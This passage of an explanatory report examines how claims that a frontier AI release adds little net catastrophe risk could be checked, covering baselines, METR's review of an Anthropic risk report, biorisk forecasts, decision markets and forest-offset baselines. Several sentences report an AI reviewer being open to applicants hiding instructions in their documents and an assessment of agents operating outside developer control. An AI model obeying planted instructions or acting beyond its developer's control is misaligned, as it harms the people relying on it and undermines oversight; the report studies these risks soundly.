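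The co-author's post concedes that the approach is less suitable where the outcome depends on individual people's actions that don't average out. A model can predict the behavior of millions of electricity customers fairly well because their differences tend to cancel. But a baseline for a frontier AI release depends on a handful of companies and governments, and one chief executive's decision could change it. The baseline is therefore, by the defenders' own account, among the parts of the problem where formal methods help least.

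### Where the research is heading

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a large program based on these ideas. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 version of its plan, gives the example of a specification that sets an upper limit on the probability of harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". This specification limits added risk, with inaction as the baseline.

The program has changed course because AI advanced faster than its designers expected. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the program dropped plans to fund specialized AI for this work because general models would probably gain many of the same abilities anyway. According to Ammann, the £18 million went to tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs. Ammann says governments are now less likely to agree in time to require powerful AI to work through a verified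 gate. The program now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

Faster proof-writing helps with only part of the problem, because a proof can't correct a wrong assumption about the baseline. The do-nothing comparison is most practical in some of the areas Ammann hopes to reach later, such as electricity grids. Engineers could simulate a grid with and without an AI controller under the same weather and demand, and would have years of records from before the controller existed. For the release of a frontier model, a verifier would have to rely on forecasts for the most important facts about the baseline.

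## How far claims about net risk can be checked

A net-risk claim is a claim that releasing a system changes the total probability of catastrophe by no more than a stated amount, counting any hazards the system reduces. A developer that can't prove this limit can still offer evidence for it. The claim has several parts, listed here from easiest to hardest to check.

| Part of the claim | Evidence an outsider can get | What usually stays hidden |
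|---|---|---|
| The system's own capabilities and safeguards | Tests, uplift trials, incident records, outside reviews | Failures that the developer hasn't noticed |
| A rival's capabilities and safeguards | Tests of its public models, reviews it agrees to | Private safeguards and unreleased models |
| Whether users would switch | Where customers go after bans, outages or price rises | What attackers do |
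| How other developers and governments would react | Plans, public statements, forecasts | What they would have done otherwise |
| The total change in risk | Forecasts | Everything in the world that didn't happen |

The choice of baseline determines which parts matter most. Comparing with a world without such systems requires little information about rivals, while the competitor baseline depends on the second and third rows.

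### The developer's own system

Tests and uplift trials measure what a system can do, and a developer can let outsiders repeat them, but the evidence can still be thin. In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic rated the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would cause a catastrophe by automating research as very low. Most of the company's autonomy tests had already become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

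METR reviewed this part of the report in March and April 2026. In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the evaluators agreed with the rating but found that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish it. They had several reasons:

- The lowest answer on offer was a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% had to give the same answer.
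- Five of the 16 employees first chose a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five to clarify what they meant, which could bias the results toward low risk.
- The survey's opening lines said that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher risk level in or out, and the key table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".
- Anthropic considered only full automation. If AI ran all the experiments while people chose the direction of research, progress could still speed up enormously.
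- Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology, without arguing explicitly that automation would become dangerous there first.

After the follow-up, 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, and METR expected Anthropic to correct that statement. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

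METR accepted the rating because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests. People had also used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field. Evidence from public use is available only after a model is released, so it can't help with the decision to release.

None of the five claims that METR singled out compared Anthropic with its actual rivals. The closest was Anthropic's claim that the risk would also be very low if every developer had similar models and practices, and METR agreed with it. The review therefore supports the claim that the absolute risk from one hazard is low, which limits how much risk the model could add through that hazard, but METR did not test a claim about net risk.

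Reviewers also depend on the company's cooperation. Anthropic gave METR non-public material and kept a general right to veto publication, but removed nothing. After reviewing an earlier Anthropic report in 2025, METR wrote that it had taken many claims on good faith and that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

A company can be wrong about its own safeguards without trying to mislead anyone. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months. According to Mowshowitz, the traffic was labeled for internal use and came from about 50,000 people. Testing the public service would not have revealed the gap, because it affected only contractors. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 *Risk Report*, where it also retroactively raised one of its February ratings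 from "very low" to "low".

### A threshold that needs less guesswork

Another response to weak evidence is to write rules that depend less on hypothetical comparisons. Anthropic did this in July 2026 when it reworded its threshold for the automation of AI research. The threshold now requires progress to be twice as fast as both the fastest earlier pace sustained over at least three generations of models and the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect.

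Suppose the company's fastest earlier pace was 10 units of progress a year. (The figures in this section are invented unless a named source gives them.) Research has since become harder, so the pace would now be 4 units without AI tools, but with them it is still 10. AI has made progress 2.5 times as fast as it would otherwise be, but the company has not crossed the threshold because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic confirms in the policy's list of changes that it would not count this as crossing the threshold, even if it estimated that progress was dramatically faster than it would be without advanced AI tools.

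Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. If other obstacles slow research as much as AI speeds it up, the trend may well continue at its old pace. This rule is sensible for an early warning, and outsiders can check a historical pace more easily than an imagined one, but the rule measures added risk poorly. In the example, AI tools account for 6 of the 10 units of progress each year, and a world without the tools would not have any danger that comes with those 6 units.

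The rewording also makes the threshold harder to cross, which matters because the company that made the change is bound by the threshold. Mowshowitz finds the new wording acceptable, though harder to understand. He objects more generally to companies changing their thresholds when a model is about to reach them, because a commitment is meant to fix the response in advance.

### A rival's system

Anyone can test a rival developer's public models, but the rival decides who sees its safeguards. Anthropic concedes in an appendix to its policy that it will often lack the information to know whether its commitments about competitors apply, and will have to use its best judgment.

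An outside reviewer with access to several companies can compare them more reliably than companies can by guessing about each other. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally. METR examined all four over the same month for the risk of rogue deployments, in which agents operate outside their developer's control. But participation was voluntary, and the company with the weakest safeguards has the most reason to stay out.

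Evaluators can also compare two systems without knowing how dangerous either one is. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, propose a method for organizations that want to replace an existing process with AI but have no record of which past decisions were right. They call such a record "ground truth" and say it may be missing because it is unknowable, delayed, expensive to collect, or withheld by whoever has it. Courts, for example, can't know what a defendant they kept in jail would have done on bail. In a net-risk claim, rivals withhold the details of their safeguards, and the risk in the world that didn't happen is unknowable.

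The method gives both systems the same inputs and compares them in up to three ways:

- Predictability is how little a system's answers change when someone repeats or rewords a question.
- Capability covers scores on standard tests, as well as accuracy, speed and cost on the task itself.
- Interaction dominance is how well each system does against the other in simple games, such as trying to change the other's mind.

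One system counts as better overall only if it is at least as good as the other on every chosen measure and better on at least one. Otherwise the evaluators have to call the two incomparable and state what further tests could show which is better.

Chen, Ma and colleagues tried the first half of the procedure on an organization that has two people score each application and calls in a third if they disagree too much. They replaced one of the two with a language model. The model's scores were stable across repeated runs, but it agreed with human reviewers less often than the humans agreed with each other. It also showed signs that it might favor large vendors, and it made the process vulnerable to applicants who hide instructions to the model in their documents. The researchers could reach these useful findings without knowing which applications deserved to succeed.

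The method is much less useful for catastrophe risk because it assumes, as in the case study, that the existing process has a tolerable level of risk and that the AI brings no new kind of risk serious enough to overwhelm the safeguards. A competitor's system may not meet the first condition, and a developer claiming low net risk has to demonstrate the second. Predictability can also mislead, because a model that reliably helps attackers is more predictable than one that helps them half the time. The most promising way to use the method to compare two AI systems would be a narrow test, such as giving both the same dangerous requests and counting how many each refuses.

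### Whether users would switch

After a company tightens its filters, it can count the customers who leave, and a rival can count its new customers, but neither can easily tell which are attackers. Investigators sometimes identify people a company has banned for misuse and could try to find out where they went next, but they will find only a few and will miss the most careful attackers.

Small samples leave a wide range of possible values for net risk. Suppose investigators trace 20 banned attackers and find that 14 of them, or 70%, moved to a competitor's system. The 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 46% to 88%. If the company's system alone would create 2.0 points of catastrophe risk, and the same share of that risk would exist anyway through the competitor's system, the interval for the added risk runs from about 0.2 to 1.1 points. The company could not show that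 it met a 1-point limit, even if the 20 were a random sample.

### How companies and governments would react

People's reactions to a release depend on decisions they haven't made yet, so most of the evidence comes from forecasts. Conditional forecasts are the useful kind, because they give the probability of one event if another happens first. A regulator might ask how likely a rival is to release a comparable system within a year if this developer releases its own, and how likely if it doesn't. The difference between the two probabilities is an estimate of the rival's reaction.

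One weakness of conditional forecasts is that only one of the conditions comes true. If the developer releases the system, people can check the forecast that assumed release against what happens, but they can never score the forecast that assumed no release.

The other is that the condition itself carries information. Suppose the world is equally likely to be calm, with a 2% risk of catastrophe, or tense, with a 10% risk. Releasing the system adds 1 percentage point in either case. The developer can tell which world it is in, and releases the system 80% of the time in a calm world but only 20% of the time in a tense one.

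| | Chance that the world is calm | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| If the developer releases | 80% | 4.6% |
| If the developer withholds | 20% | 8.4% |

Both conditional forecasts are correct, but their difference makes the release appear to lower the risk by 3.8 points when it raises it by 1. This happens because a release is evidence that the world is in a safer state, which lowers the forecast by more than the harm from the release raises it. Forecasters can avoid the problem by assuming that a coin toss decides whether the developer releases the system. The forecasts then differ only because of the release, but the real decision won't be made by a coin toss, so even the forecast for the option chosen is harder to score.

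### Why events can't settle the total

Even if people could observe many copies of the world, they would need an enormous number of them to measure a small difference in catastrophe risk. Suppose researchers could release the system in some worlds and withhold it in others, then count the catastrophes. Statisticians have a standard formula for the number of worlds needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²

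Here p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two risks. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. To tell 6.0% from 5.5%, researchers would need about 34,000 independent worlds in each group. The numbers below use the risks from the original example with four baselines.

| Baseline | Risks compared | Added risk | Worlds needed in each group |
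|---|---|---|---|
| No deployment | 6.0% and 2.0% | 4.0 points | About 370 |
| Coordinated pause that holds | 6.0% and 3.0% | 3.0 points | About 750 |
| Status quo | 6.0% and 5.5% | 0.5 points | About 34,000 |
| Competitor | 6.0% and 5.9% | 0.1 points | About 880,000 |

The number of observations needed to detect a difference in risk rises roughly with the inverse square of that difference, so claims would be hardest to confirm under the baselines that make the release look safest. People can observe only one world, so they can't make any of the four comparisons.

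Researchers can instead count more frequent events, such as failed attacks or dangerous requests that got past a filter. Changes in those counts are easier to detect, but converting them into an estimate of catastrophe risk requires assuming how often these events lead to catastrophe. Manski's bounds show that without assumptions like this, researchers can say little about what would have happened under the baseline.

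Even the absolute risk from a single hazard can be very uncertain. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August report estimates the risk from novel biological weapons by multiplying three probabilities:

- a 1–10% chance that a given group attempts to develop one
- a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds
- a 5–20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident

Multiplying the low ends gives 1 in 200,000 per decade for each group, and multiplying the high ends gives 1 in 500. The overall estimates he reports run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which is what about ten such groups would produce. The top of that range is 400 times the bottom. A developer could use only these estimates to report that its system made the world safer, by taking the low end for the release world and the high end for the baseline.

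### Forecasts of biological risk

The most direct evidence about a total comes from asking people to estimate it. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent forecasting records. They estimated the probability that people would deliberately or accidentally cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various advances in AI would change that probability.

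| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards remove 0.85 of the 0.95 points that the influenza scenario adds to the baseline. But they include a legal requirement for companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. An AI developer can't impose that requirement on its own, so it can't credit its filters with the whole reduction.

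The 0.3% is the experts' overall forecast for 2028, given the AI they expected by then. It is therefore closer to the status quo baseline than to a no-AI baseline, and subtracting it from 1.5% doesn't give the full contribution of the more capable models.

OpenAI's o3 had met the condition about virologists by April 2025, though most participants had expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. If the conditional forecasts were right, the overall forecast should then have risen toward 1.5%, but the median in a later survey of 77 people was still 0.3%.

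Parry, Williams and colleagues report that later survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The comparison is rough because the two groups of forecasters were different and the second survey also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. Still, it suggests that people may predict that a future advance will change risk a lot, then barely change their forecasts when it arrives.

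The later survey was linked to the laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran in 2025, which gave the forecasters something checkable to predict.

| Group | Predicted success without AI | Predicted success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

AI did well on a written test sooner than the experts in the first survey expected, and it helped people at a laboratory bench less than the experts in the second survey expected. The superforecasters came closest in the second survey. Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were small, so the sizes of the gaps between them are somewhat noisy, but they consider the ordering robust.

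Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When forecasters were asked to imagine a future trial in which AI multiplied success by five, their median estimate was 0.7%. The trial results therefore inform their estimates of total risk, but a fivefold increase in laboratory success only about doubles those estimates.

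Forecasters also agreed more closely after they had seen the trial results and each other's estimates. Before that, the middle half of their outbreak forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Closer agreement may come from better information or from people moving toward the group.

The outbreak forecasts will never get much of a test either. If 2028 passes without an epidemic, forecasts of 0.3% and 1.5% will both look right. If the annual risk stayed constant, the evidence would favor the lower figure by 20 to 1 only after about 250 years without an epidemic.

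### Paying for honest forecasts

Paying people for accurate forecasts normally encourages honesty, but it does so less reliably when the forecasts determine which option is chosen. In a decision market, people bet on what would happen under each option, and a decision maker picks the one with the best predicted outcome. Bets on the other options are void because nobody can learn what those options would have led to.

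*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the problem through the example of a manager who uses a market's forecasts to choose between two software developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes that B's figure is right but A's should be 70%. If the expert honestly corrects A's figure, the manager still hires B and the expert earns nothing for the correction. The expert can do better by pretending that B is incompetent and pushing B's figure below 70%. The manager then hires A, and the expert collects the reward for improving A's forecast.

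A developer can release an AI system or withhold it. Someone with inside knowledge of what would follow a release earns nothing from that knowledge if the developer withholds the system. That person can therefore profit by exaggerating the baseline risk, which is the danger of withholding the system.

Chen, Kash and colleagues prove that a market can reliably reward honesty about every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The decision maker draws the final choice at random, with high odds for the favorite and low odds for the rest, and the market divides each payoff by the probability of the option drawn. If an option has a 1% chance, its payoffs are multiplied by 100, so a $1,000 reward becomes $100,000. On average, the larger payoff offsets the lower chance of receiving it, so experts gain nothing by steering the decision. But as the chance of an unpopular option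 approaches zero, the market's largest possible payout grows without limit.

For a release, this means sometimes choosing the option that looks more dangerous. If withholding carries a 5.5% risk and release a 6.0% risk, a 1% chance of releasing anyway adds only 0.005 percentage points of risk on average. If release carries a 50% risk, the same 1% chance adds 0.445 points. Few regulators would accept that much added risk to encourage honest forecasts. Forecasters also can't collect payment after an extinction, so the payments give them no reason to report that risk accurately.

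The proof also assumes that experts care which option wins only because it affects their payoffs from the market. An AI company's employees and investors have other reasons to care, and they have much of the relevant knowledge.

Without a lottery, a regulator can still get part of what it needs. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) considers a forecaster whose predictions lead directly to a choice. Some scoring rules reward the forecaster for identifying the best option and describing its consequences accurately. But no rule can ensure that accurate forecasts about the rejected options score higher than inaccurate ones. A regulator could therefore get honest advice on whether to release a system and an honest estimate of the risk that follows. It could not reward an accurate estimate of added risk, because that also depends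 on what would have happened under the option it rejected.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests having experts forecast a proxy for the final outcome, so that the decision maker can simply take the option that looks best. For an AI release, the proxy might be an independent panel's risk estimates for both options a year later. Those estimates could settle every bet, but forecasters would be predicting the panel's opinion, which could be wrong in the same way as their own.

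### Baselines set by people who gain from them

Forest conservation is a rare case in which researchers could check a large set of baselines against later events. A project that protects a forest can sell carbon credits for the trees it saves. To calculate the number of credits, its developers forecast how much forest people would have cleared without the project. A higher forecast means more credits, just as a higher baseline risk lowers an AI system's calculated added risk.

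*Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work* (West et al., 2023) studied 26 projects in six countries on three continents. It compared each project with a synthetic control, a combination of several unprotected areas that closely matches the project's forest before the project began. Later changes in those areas show roughly what would have happened to the forest without protection.

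Suppose a project forecasts that people would clear 1,000 hectares without the project, and they clear 400. Against that baseline, it claims to have saved 600 hectares. If the matched areas lost the equivalent of 450 hectares, the project really saved 50, a twelfth of what it claimed.

Most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the rest had reduced it by much less than they claimed. West and colleagues attribute this to the gap between the projects' forecasts and what happened in the control areas, and call for urgent changes to how projects set their baselines. *Forest carbon offsets are failing*, a commentary by Jones and Lewis (2023) in the same issue of *Science*, likewise concluded that projects had overestimated their emission reductions.

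Verra, the largest certifier of carbon credits, questioned the study's methods. It also rejected *The Guardian*'s description of many credits as "worthless", which was based partly on an earlier version of the research. According to Third World Network, however, Verra accepted that there was room for improvement, and in November 2023 it published a new method under which it leads and manages the setting of baselines itself.

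The forecasting errors mostly favored the sellers, whereas honest mistakes should fall in both directions. Developers can produce that pattern by picking the most profitable assumptions when a method leaves room for judgment, even if each assumption is defensible. But the study doesn't show that anyone cheated, since deforestation is hard to predict and a government policy or a fall in crop prices can make an honest forecast too high.

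AI developers have a similar motive and more freedom to exaggerate, since nobody can observe a comparable world without their system. A forecast that overstates rivals' recklessness could therefore go uncorrected for years. Following Verra's reform, someone other than the developer could make the forecast, but a certifier that earns money from issuing credits also has an interest in the result. For AI, a regulator could choose the forecasters, pay them a fee that doesn't depend on their answer, and have them publish the baseline before the developer reports its own estimate of post-release risk.
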